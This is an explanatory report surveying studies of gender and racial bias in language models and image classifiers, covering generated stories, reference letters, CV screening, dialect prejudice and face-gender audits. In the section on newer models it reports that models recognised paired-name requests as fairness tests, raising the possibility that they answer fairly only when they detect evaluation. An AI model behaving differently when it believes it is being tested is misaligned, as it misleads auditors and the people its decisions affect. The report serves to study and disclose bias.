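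In InstructGPT's stories, the words most typical of men included "created", "invented" and "tinkering", while those typical of women included "learning", "graduated" and "striving". In one story, a female genius was beautiful and had many suitors, but wanted only her true love. Her male counterpart was a talented inventor whose one flaw was arrogance. In the original GPT-3's stories, "won" was typical of men, and "loves" and "cares" were typical of women.

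Shihadeh and colleagues also scored the verbs and adjectives using other researchers' word lists. In both models, men scored higher on power, agency (control over one's own life) and dominance, while women scored higher on positive sentiment. These scores are better evidence than the individual words, which are open to selective reading. "Decided", for example, was far more typical of men in InstructGPT's stories but slightly more typical of women in GPT-3's. Shihadeh and colleagues also interpret the link between women and the word "given" as a sign that women don't get credit for their achievements in the model's stories, but one verb is weak evidence for that.

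A March 2024 UNESCO report examined GPT-2, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2, according to *New Report Highlights Urgent Need for Addressing Gender Bias in AI Systems* (2024), an announcement by IRCAI, the research centre that produced the report with UNESCO. The report's best-known result, given in Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* (2024), is that one of the models described women in domestic roles four times as often as men. The report also found associations between women's names and "home", "family" and "children", and between men's names and "business", "executive", "salary" and "career". All three models are now several generations old.

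People also use chatbots to write documents that affect careers. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, asked ChatGPT for reference letters for two 22-year-old students at UCLA, and gave it no other details except their names and genders. ChatGPT praised Kelly's interpersonal skills and called her a "well-liked member" of the academic community, while it called Joseph a "natural leader" and a "role model". The wording matters because studies of real letters, cited in the paper, found that employers tend to regard people as more hirable when a letter describes them as leaders rather than as kind and helpful.

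For their main experiment, they gave ChatGPT and another model, Alpaca, a short biography to work from, as a real user would. They compared word choice using an odds ratio. Suppose "ambitious" accounts for 30 of 1,000 adjectives in letters for men and 10 of 1,000 in letters for women. The odds ratio is then (30/970) / (10/990), or about 3.1, where 1 means no difference. They also compared the share of sentences that were formal, positive or agentic, meaning they presented the person as someone who leads and takes initiative.

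Wan and colleagues also tested whether the praise a model invented was more biased than the rest. A program compared each sentence of a letter with the biography and marked those the biography did not support, which the model must have made up. This separates a letter that accurately calls a man a leader because his biography lists three leadership posts from one that invents the posts. The researchers found significant gender bias in the letters of both models.

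### The gender of the main character

GPT-3.5's stories about people in different jobs mostly featured women, the reverse of what we would expect if models simply put men in careers and women at home. In the 2024 study *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, write roughly 2,100 stories about "a day in the life" of people in 66 occupations. The prompts did not mention gender, and people associate half of the occupations with men. In a sample with 27 stories for each occupation, 1,171 main characters (66%) were women and 609 were men.

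In occupations that people associate with women, nearly every character was a woman. The occupations that people associate with men divided into three groups:

- Carpenters, butchers, bartenders and several others were even more male than people's stereotypes.
- Doctors, lawyers, research scientists and astronauts were women in at least 80% of stories.
- Executives, bankers, professors and pilots were close to an even split.

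So GPT-3.5 did not produce more men than women for leadership, at least as represented by the word "executive". Chen and colleagues found even larger majorities of women in stories by ten language models, so GPT-3.5 was not unusual. But it still exaggerated gender differences between occupations. It made most occupations almost entirely male or almost entirely female, with few in between, whereas people's ratings of the same occupations were spread fairly evenly along the scale.

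A smaller study of the same model, GPT-3.5, seems to have found a different result. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) counted 172 female characters in 360 stories and describes a modest skew towards men. That share is 47.8%, with a 95% interval of about ±5 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. The study also used only nine occupations. The overall share of women depends on which occupations a researcher includes, so the results for individual occupations are more informative.

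Stories about talking animals also lack a majority of female characters. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to continue a story in which a talking animal says that it must go to a farm, a kitchen, a river or a store. The animal was male in 40.6% of the 23,800 stories and female in 2.2%. In the rest, the models wrote "it" or avoided pronouns.

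| Author | Male | Female | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% |
| People | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |

Contrary to expectation, the domestic setting did not increase the share of female animals, which was 1.8% in the kitchen and 2.4% on the farm.

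The figures for people come from a survey of 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine. These readers are not a cross-section of the public, and they saw only the river version. On that version, people wrote female animals nearly five times as often as the models, which did so 2.8% of the time. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have corrected for bias in stories about human occupations, which researchers had often criticized, and never thought about animals. They have no direct evidence of what the developers did, but their guess would explain why female characters are the majority in the occupation stories and almost absent from the animal stories. A developer who tested only the occupation stories would not find the bias in the animal stories.

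### Newer chatbots

Most chatbots will now say no if asked whether women are worse leaders than men, but they can still associate men and women with different things. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues showed this in 2025 in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*. They adapted the psychological test behind WEAT so that it needs no access to embeddings. The test gives a chatbot a list of words and two names, such as a man's and a woman's, and instructs it to write one of the names next to each word. It covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Eight models that did well on direct questions about bias still produced stereotyped pairings, such as men with science.

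Models can also show gender bias in the ages they assign, which a count of women would not reveal. In *Age and Gender Distortion in Online Media and Large Language Models*, also from 2025, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write résumés for men and women in the same occupations. ChatGPT made the women younger and less experienced. This matters for leadership because senior posts usually go to people with long careers.

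Ding and colleagues asked GPT-4 for two lines of dialogue between a woman and a man, or between two people of the same gender, in six languages. Volunteers sorted the dialogues into seven topics. The table shows the share of dialogues about career and about family or housework for each pairing, with the first speaker named first.

| Language and topic | Woman to woman | Woman to man | Man to woman | Man to man |
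|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, career | 42% | 6% | 10% | 56% |
| English, family | 4% | 20% | 2% | 6% |
| Chinese, career | 22% | 2% | 2% | 58% |
| Chinese, family | 6% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

In all six languages, career was most common in dialogues between two men. In English, the gap between two men and two women is 14 percentage points. Ding and colleagues report 100 dialogues per pairing, which gives the gap a 95% interval of about ±14 points, so the evidence for a real difference is borderline. In Chinese the gap is 36 points, which chance alone would be very unlikely to produce.

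The larger effect in English came from pairing a man with a woman. Two women discussed careers far more often than a woman and a man did. Of the English dialogues in which a woman spoke first to a man, 38% were complaints or conflicts and another 20% were about family or housework. GPT-4 apparently wrote the man and woman as a couple. A study that compared only "stories about women" with "stories about men" would miss this, because the stereotype depends on the other speaker's gender.

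In *Once Upon a Bias*, the largest of the 2026 studies, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write short bedtime stories, which yielded 62,873 usable stories. The prompts differed only in who was telling the story, the family's country of origin and whether the child was a daughter or a son. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model tested, nor GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the animal study, is still its developer's latest.

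Muthukumarana and colleagues counted words about agency (such as initiative and achievement) and communion (such as warmth and care). After adjusting for the model, narrator and country, they found that stories for sons had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words. The direction of both differences was the same for all 35 countries and all 12 kinds of narrator. Family words were 3.7% less common in stories for sons.

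Career words were more than twice as common for sons, but this result is weak. The list had only eight words, which occurred 320 times in the entire collection, and three of the models never used any of them. Bedtime stories are unlikely to mention salaries or executives, so the study is much better evidence about warmth and initiative than about careers.

Newer models were not reliably less biased. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the largest shift, with a ratio of agency to communion words about 49% higher for sons than for daughters, compared with 16% for all the models combined. Mistral 7B, an open model from 2024, showed almost no shift.

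Agency words rose from 32.1 to 34.9 per 1,000, or about half a word in a 200-word story, which a parent might not notice. Three people also compared 50 pairs of stories without counting words. Their judgements of warmth agreed fairly well with the counts (correlation 0.67), but the correlations for agency (0.25) and family (0.12) could not be distinguished from zero. So the models clearly choose somewhat different words for girls and boys, but the counts do not establish that the heroes of the boys' stories act more boldly. The child who hears the story may also not have the same gender as its hero.

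Other studies look at plot and setting. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) found that stories by the Chinese model Qwen-3-8B used "forest" and "river" more for male characters and "kitchen" and "garden" more for female ones. *Insidious by Design* (2026), a close reading of generated stories, reports that stories about men end with the character moving forward, while stories about women, which may be better written, end with emotion. A word count could easily miss this pattern, but a close reading can't show how common it is.

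### When people write with a model's suggestions

Biased text has more influence if people adopt it as their own. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *Anti-stereotypical Predictive Text Suggestions Do Not Reliably Yield Anti-stereotypical Writing*, tested whether they do, using 414 people who wrote short stories on their phones. Of these, 340 saw up to three suggestions for the next word, as on an ordinary phone keyboard, and 74 saw none. The suggestions came from Llama 2, which had secret instructions to favour certain characters. In a story about a new president's first 100 days, it was told to favour a male president for some writers and a female one for others.

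The table shows the share of women among characters whose gender became clear, calculated from the ratios that Baumler and Daumé report.

| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions of a man | Suggestions of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 6% | 3% | 30% |
| Doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% |
| Detective's partner | 13% | 9% | 42% |

Stereotyped suggestions made no significant difference, mainly because people already wrote mostly about men. The group without suggestions was also so small that the experiment could have missed a small effect. Suggestions of a woman did change the stories, but men were still the majority in all three. People were more likely to reject a word that would have made the president or the detective's partner a woman than one that would have made them a man.

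This limits what a fairer model can achieve by itself. Baumler and Daumé calculate that if a model suggested male and female detectives equally often, about 25% of the detectives in the finished stories would be women. That is nearly double the share without any suggestions, so the model influences the stories, but the writers' own expectations influence them more.

The influence was probably not the same for everyone. People with only elementary English overrode the suggestions less often than any other group, so they are more exposed to any bias the suggestions contain. The participants were also writing stories for pay and may have cared less about the result than someone writing for themselves. On the other hand, they saw only one word at a time, and Baumler and Daumé cite earlier research in which whole-paragraph suggestions changed writers' opinions more than shorter ones did. Someone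 who asks a chatbot for a complete reference letter has to notice that "well-liked" could have been "natural leader" before they can change it.

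## Racial bias in language models' judgements of people

Employers can have a language model rate applicants, rank them or recommend a salary. To test whether race affects these judgements, researchers give a model the same CV twice and change only the name, for example from Emily to Lakisha. Any consistent difference in the answers must then come from the name. The same method works with one statement written in two dialects.

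In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar experiment on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles for real US job adverts, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

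Most pairs reveal nothing, because the model gives both applicants the same answer. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted just the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and just the Black-named one in 443. The gap in callbacks is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12%.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split. It uses only the pairs with different answers:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186.

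If the name made no difference, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the preference for white names is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### CV screening in 2024

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that turn a whole document into one embedding. An employer could use such a model to find the CVs with the highest cosine similarity to a job advert. Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 CVs and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each description, they took the closest 10% of CVs and checked whether each group appeared equally often.

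White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's names in 11.1%. Black men's names did worst, losing to white men's names in all 27 tests and to Black women's names in 66.7%. These percentages show how often the tests found significant differences, not how large they were. Because the tests used more than three million comparisons, even a small difference could be significant.

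In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious CVs from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They assigned names, education and experience at random instead of building identical pairs. With so many CVs, other differences between the groups average out. The table compares each group with white men. The last column is based on an employer accepting everyone who scores at least 80, which about 35% of the applicants did.

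| Group | Difference in score | Difference in chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |

GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of a third of a point out of 100 probably means that a few applicants' scores moved by five points, sometimes across the cut-off.

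The table also shows why a test of race alone can mislead. The average is 0.038 for Black men and women and 0.112 for white men and women, a gap of only 0.074 points, because the advantage for Black women more than cancels the penalty for Black men. The researchers later extended the study to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models. Their summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that all five models favoured women and most scored Black men below white men.

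Both teams found that Black men did worst, but their results for women differ, possibly in part because they tested different types of model. Wilson and Caliskan's models match documents, while An and colleagues used chatbots, whose developers try to train prejudice out of them. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) also tested chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, but found a preference for white women's names, whereas An and colleagues found that Black women did best.

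Even studies of the same model can produce conflicting results. GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores in An and colleagues' study, but in Gao and colleagues' test its callback rate was 1.92 percentage points higher for men. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two CV studies of the same version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none.

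Measured bias may depend as much on the kind of answer requested as on the model. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested salary estimates for 2,484 CVs from five older models, including GPT-3.5. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert, and in all ten combinations men got the higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent. Part of the gender gap is explained by wording, because the men's CVs contained words such as "decisive" where the women's had words such as "empathetic". When the wording was identical, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role.

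### What else a name reveals

A name can also suggest education, income and citizenship, as well as age, because names go in and out of fashion. If a model gives Lakisha a lower score than Emily, it may be reacting to class as well as race, and swapping names alone cannot separate the two.

Names also differ in how often they occur in training text. Wilson and Caliskan's main test used white names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names, roughly in line with the US population. When they used equally common names, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Some of the preference for white names may therefore have been a preference for common names. But the rarer white names included Wilbert and Bennie, which may suggest an older applicant, so age may also have affected the result.

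Researchers control for these signals in several ways:

- Gao and colleagues stated the applicant's age and education in the profile and kept them the same within each pair, so the model had less reason to guess them from the name.
- Wilson and Caliskan gave everyone the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans.
- Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names per group, so that no single name could decide the result.
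- *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a CV with no name. One Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with none, which a comparison between the named CVs alone would not reveal.

With all of these methods, a name can still signal class as well as race. Keita and colleagues tried to make race clearer by adding memberships and languages to the CVs, but the model may then be responding to the membership rather than to race. Four models also recognized the intended group in nearly all the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab CVs they checked, but in only 8% of the white ones. For the white CVs, they mostly answered that they could not tell.

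Removing names doesn't make a CV anonymous. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's CVs used words like "cared" more often and men's used words like "repaired". *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine open models in which the prose of CVs without names still revealed who the applicants were.

### Names and newer models

Of the 13 models from 2024 or later in Gao and colleagues' experiment, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, and four showed no significant preference. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

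Gao and colleagues attribute the change to post-training. That is plausible, but their comparison includes only one "before" model. The result also conflicts with An and colleagues' finding that most of the chatbots they tested, several from 2024, gave Black men lower scores. This may be because Gao and colleagues' race gap combines men and women, so an advantage for Black women could hide a penalty for Black men.

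That penalty does not appear in every task. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job-seekers and rate their interest in adverts from 1 to 10. When the wording subtly excluded some groups, Black characters gave the lowest ratings, but men and women gave almost the same ratings (6.78 and 6.80).

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models that were current in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They made 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons with white applicants was significant after correction for multiple tests. Black job applicants scored about 0.05 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, but after that correction the difference could be due to chance. Being listed first had at least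 as large an effect as any name.

A model might give fair answers only because it recognizes the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models the same application under four names, the models ranked all four versions equally every time, and later described 89% of such requests as tests of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore also mixed applications of different quality, which the models rarely described as tests, and still found no racial gap. For hiring, the data rule out an average penalty of more than about 0.05 places in the ranking, but for lending and triage a larger penalty remains possible.

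In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about short biographies. All 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. But 18 also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points, although the difference was significant in only seven. The models appear to have reversed the bias on hireability, which researchers ask about most often, but kept a stereotype about self-discipline, which is relevant to hiring.

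### Stories that mention no race

In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues let the models choose characters' names instead of supplying them, as researchers do in a paired test. They collected 500,000 short stories from five models from 2022 and 2023: ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The prompts described Americans at school, at work or in relationships, and did not mention race. Half included a difference in power, such as a star student who helps a struggling one.

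The researchers estimated race from first names. "Maria", for example, counted as 72.3% Latino. Between 71% and 84% of the characters were white, depending on the model and setting, which is more than their share of the US population. To see who got which role, Shieh and colleagues calculated

subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate roles / group's share of dominant roles.

A ratio above 1 means the group appears more often as the person who needs help. The table applies the same idea to how often a name appeared in the school stories.

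| Name | Star student | Struggling student | Struggling / star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.5 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |

In one of Claude 2.0's stories, John tutors Maria in Spanish, her native language. When the prompts involved no difference in power, Maria appeared only 550 times in the school stories, so the models mostly included her in stories that required a struggling character.

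Shieh and colleagues conclude that the models were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to leave out minority characters or give them subordinate roles. The largest of these figures need careful interpretation, because a ratio becomes very large when a name almost never appears in the dominant role. This is the case for Juan, and a few more stories about him as a star student would greatly change his ratio. The counts for Maria are much firmer evidence.

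### Judging people by their dialect

A person's way of writing can also indicate race. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up".

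The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and measured the probability of various adjectives as the next word. The association of a word *x* with the dialect is

mean of ln [P(x | dialect version) / P(x | standard version)].

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the dialect version and 0.01 after the standard one, that pair contributes ln 2, or about 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model associates the word more with the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found similar results with 2,000 unpaired tweets in each variety, which they also used because people who write in different dialects often write about different things.

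One study tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for overt stereotypes, which appear when the prompt names a racial group, and covert ones, which appear when only the dialect suggests it. GPT-4's top overt words for African Americans included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious", while its top covert words were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models' covert stereotypes most resembled those that Americans expressed in a 1933 survey, but were more negative.

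The dialect also affected decisions. The models linked its speakers less with jobs such as professor and economist, and more with jobs such as cook and guard. In an imaginary trial where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of the others. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of the others. These gaps show that the dialect alone can change the models' verdict, but they do not predict actual sentences, because no real court would decide a case this way.

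Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against any departure from standard English could explain the results. They also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training included human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from −0.22 to 1.05, but that of the covert ones barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence about the effect of human feedback.

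*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, on the same tweet pairs. The models rated the dialect versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and the gap grew when they were shown both versions together, as they might be when ranking applicants. Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias further. The paper presents this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' result, but they named the speakers' race rather than the dialect. A model may have learned to describe African Americans favourably while still rating their dialect poorly.

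In Törnberg's 2026 study, the same 19 models that favoured Black names all rated the writer of a text in African American English as less hireable, by an average of 30.5 percentage points. They were also 68.8 points less likely to describe the writer as educated. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias against Black names because it is easy to spot, but have left the bias against dialect largely uncorrected.

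The size of these gaps is less certain than their direction. The hiring result comes from only 15 pairs of short introductions, and Törnberg added the dialect's features systematically. Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of these features produces stronger stereotypes, so an applicant whose cover letter contains only one or two of them would probably be penalized less.

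## Image classifiers and darker skin

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In spring 2017, all three made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but two of them misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women.

### The Gender Shades audit

Existing collections of test photographs contained few darker-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because women held a large share of the seats and because most people in the African countries have much darker skin than most people in the Nordic ones.

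Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each portrait for gender and skin type, and a dermatologist decided the final skin labels on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. The annotators judged gender from names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker", because a label based on a photograph can easily be off by one type. By this grouping, 46.4% of the politicians had darker skin.

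"Gender Shades" tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service. Earlier research had found that face recognition systems tend to work better on people from the part of the world where the systems were developed, and including Face++ made it possible to check whether the same was true of gender classification. The table shows the share of each group that each system misclassified.

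| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM's system misclassified about 94 of the roughly 271 darker-skinned women, while random guessing would have misclassified about half. The 95% interval for its error rate is roughly ±6 percentage points, which is too wide to rank IBM against Face++. But chance cannot explain the gap in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

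Face++ did equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, but its error rate was 28.5 percentage points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women. An audit that compared people only by skin tone would have found error rates of 4.7% for lighter skin and 16.5% for darker skin, but missed that the whole difference came from women.

Photograph quality might have explained the disparity, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and included people of both lighter and darker skin. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, close to those for the full set. No system misclassified a lighter-skinned woman, although there were only about 27. Differences in photograph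 quality between countries are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the disparity.

### How a test set can hide the gap

A single error rate for everyone depends on who is in the test. If a share *w* of the people have lighter skin, then

overall error = *w* × error on lighter skin + (1 − *w*) × error on darker skin.

Suppose a classifier is wrong for 2% of lighter-skinned people and 20% of darker-skinned people. If 80% of the people in the test have lighter skin, the overall error is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. If half do, the overall error is 11%, even though the classifier and the gap of 18 percentage points between the two groups are the same.

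Microsoft's system was wrong for 0.7% of lighter-skinned politicians and 12.9% of darker-skinned ones. In Adience, an older set of test photographs, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. At the same error rates, the system's overall error on Adience would have been about 2.4%, compared with the 6.3% that Buolamwini and Gebru measured on the politicians. A customer who saw only the 2.4% figure would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

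### The re-audit and the companies' replies

In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the portraits through the three services again and added two more, from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| System | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
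| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

Raji and Buolamwini argue that publicly naming the companies pushed them to improve, and the companies' replies support this. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had trained its system on more varied photographs and reduced errors on darker-skinned people by a factor of up to 20. IBM responded to the audit with a new version and its own test, in which the error rate for darker-skinned women was about 3.5%. But the re-audit found nearly five times that rate, which shows why a company's own test cannot replace an independent one.

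Amazon disputed the results, saying that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software and that guessing gender is a different task from recognising a person. The second point is correct, and face matching needs separate tests, but it does not explain why Amazon's system misidentified the gender of nearly a third of darker-skinned women.

The re-audit has two weaknesses as evidence that public pressure works. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their systems may also have been improving. The companies knew about the parliamentary portraits by 2018, so some of the progress may be limited to similar photographs.

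These figures are now out of date. IBM said in 2020 that it had stopped selling general-purpose face analysis software, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove gender and age prediction from its face service.

### Whether skin tone itself is the cause

Buolamwini and Gebru warned that darker skin alone might not explain the errors. Darker skin may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training photographs.

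Differences in hair length could produce a gap in error rates between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women. Suppose a classifier doesn't use skin tone, but gets 40% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women wrong. If 80% of the darker-skinned women in a test have short hair, their error rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%. If only 20% of the lighter-skinned women have short hair, their error rate is 12%. The gap is 21 percentage points, all of it due to hair length.

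*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), by Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, tested whether skin tone itself explains the gap in accuracy by changing it while leaving the rest of the face alone. The researchers shifted the brightness of the skin or replaced its range of colours with another person's. These changes had little effect on the classifier's answers, so they concluded that skin type was not causing the gap. They then cropped the photographs to remove the hair, and found that hair length did not explain it either. A tool that identifies which parts of a photograph influence a classifier highlighted the lips, eyes and cheeks. The classifier treated lip and eye makeup as strong signs that a face was a woman's, which would put women who wear none at a disadvantage.

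In *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) created series of computer-generated faces in which one attribute, such as skin tone or hair length, changed while the others stayed roughly the same. Image generators often change other attributes too, so people also rated the attributes of each face. The usual method of comparing groups of real photographs indicated bias by gender and skin tone, but in the experiment with matched faces, errors depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

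The two studies' results agree about skin tone but seem to conflict about hair. Both could be true, because a classifier may rely on hair when it is visible and still do worse on some women's faces when hair is hidden. The studies also used different classifiers and methods.

Neither experiment fully reproduces how a camera photographs dark skin. Buolamwini and Gebru note that default camera settings often suit lighter skin, so a darker face can come out underexposed and lose detail. Darkening a well-exposed photograph on a computer keeps much of that detail. IBM employed most of Muthukumar's team and Amazon employed members of Balakrishnan's, which matters because both companies sold systems that had done badly in the audits. Even so, both experiments are better suited to finding a cause than a simple comparison of groups is.

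Skin tone alone therefore probably explains little of the gap in gender classification. This affects the remedy, because correcting the brightness of photographs would not help much if the classifier recognizes too narrow a range of appearances as female.

### Photo labels and pedestrian detection

Gender classifiers choose between two labels, but general image classifiers choose among thousands, some of which are insulting when applied to a person. In June 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and blocked the label. *Wired* found in 2018 that searches such as "gorilla" and "chimpanzee" still returned nothing, and *The New York Times* found in 2023 that the app still could not find gorillas. Blocking a label keeps the insult from appearing but does not make the classifier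 better at distinguishing the images. One incident cannot show how often such errors occurred.

The danger in pedestrian detection is that the system misses a person entirely. For *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern had crowdworkers sort pedestrians in street photographs taken from cars into lighter and darker Fitzpatrick skin types, then measured how well standard detection models located each group. Average precision, a score that penalises both missed people and false detections, was about 5 percentage points lower for darker-skinned pedestrians. Neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the difference.

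These were research models, so the result does not give the error rate of any self-driving car. Skin tone is also hard to judge when a pedestrian occupies only a small part of a street scene. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a later test of eight detectors by Xinyue Li and colleagues, found its clearest gap between age groups. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults.

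### The CLIP audit

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is an image classifier without a fixed list of labels. One part of the model turns a photograph into an embedding, and another does the same for text. To classify a photograph, a user writes possible labels, such as "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse", and CLIP returns the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. The result depends partly on which labels the user writes.

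Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and audited it on 10,000 photographs of faces labelled by race, gender and age. CLIP could choose from suitable labels for people, four animal labels, including "gorilla", and three labels related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). It chose an animal label for about 5% of the photographs. The rate was highest for Black people, at 14%, compared with less than 8% for every other racial group. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) also cite these two figures in *Ask Me Again Differently*.

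The crime labels followed a different pattern. CLIP applied them to about 16% of Black people and 25% of white people, and to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. Testing only the crime labels would have missed the racist animal labels, and readers might have expected the same racial pattern for crime if the study had tested only the animal labels.

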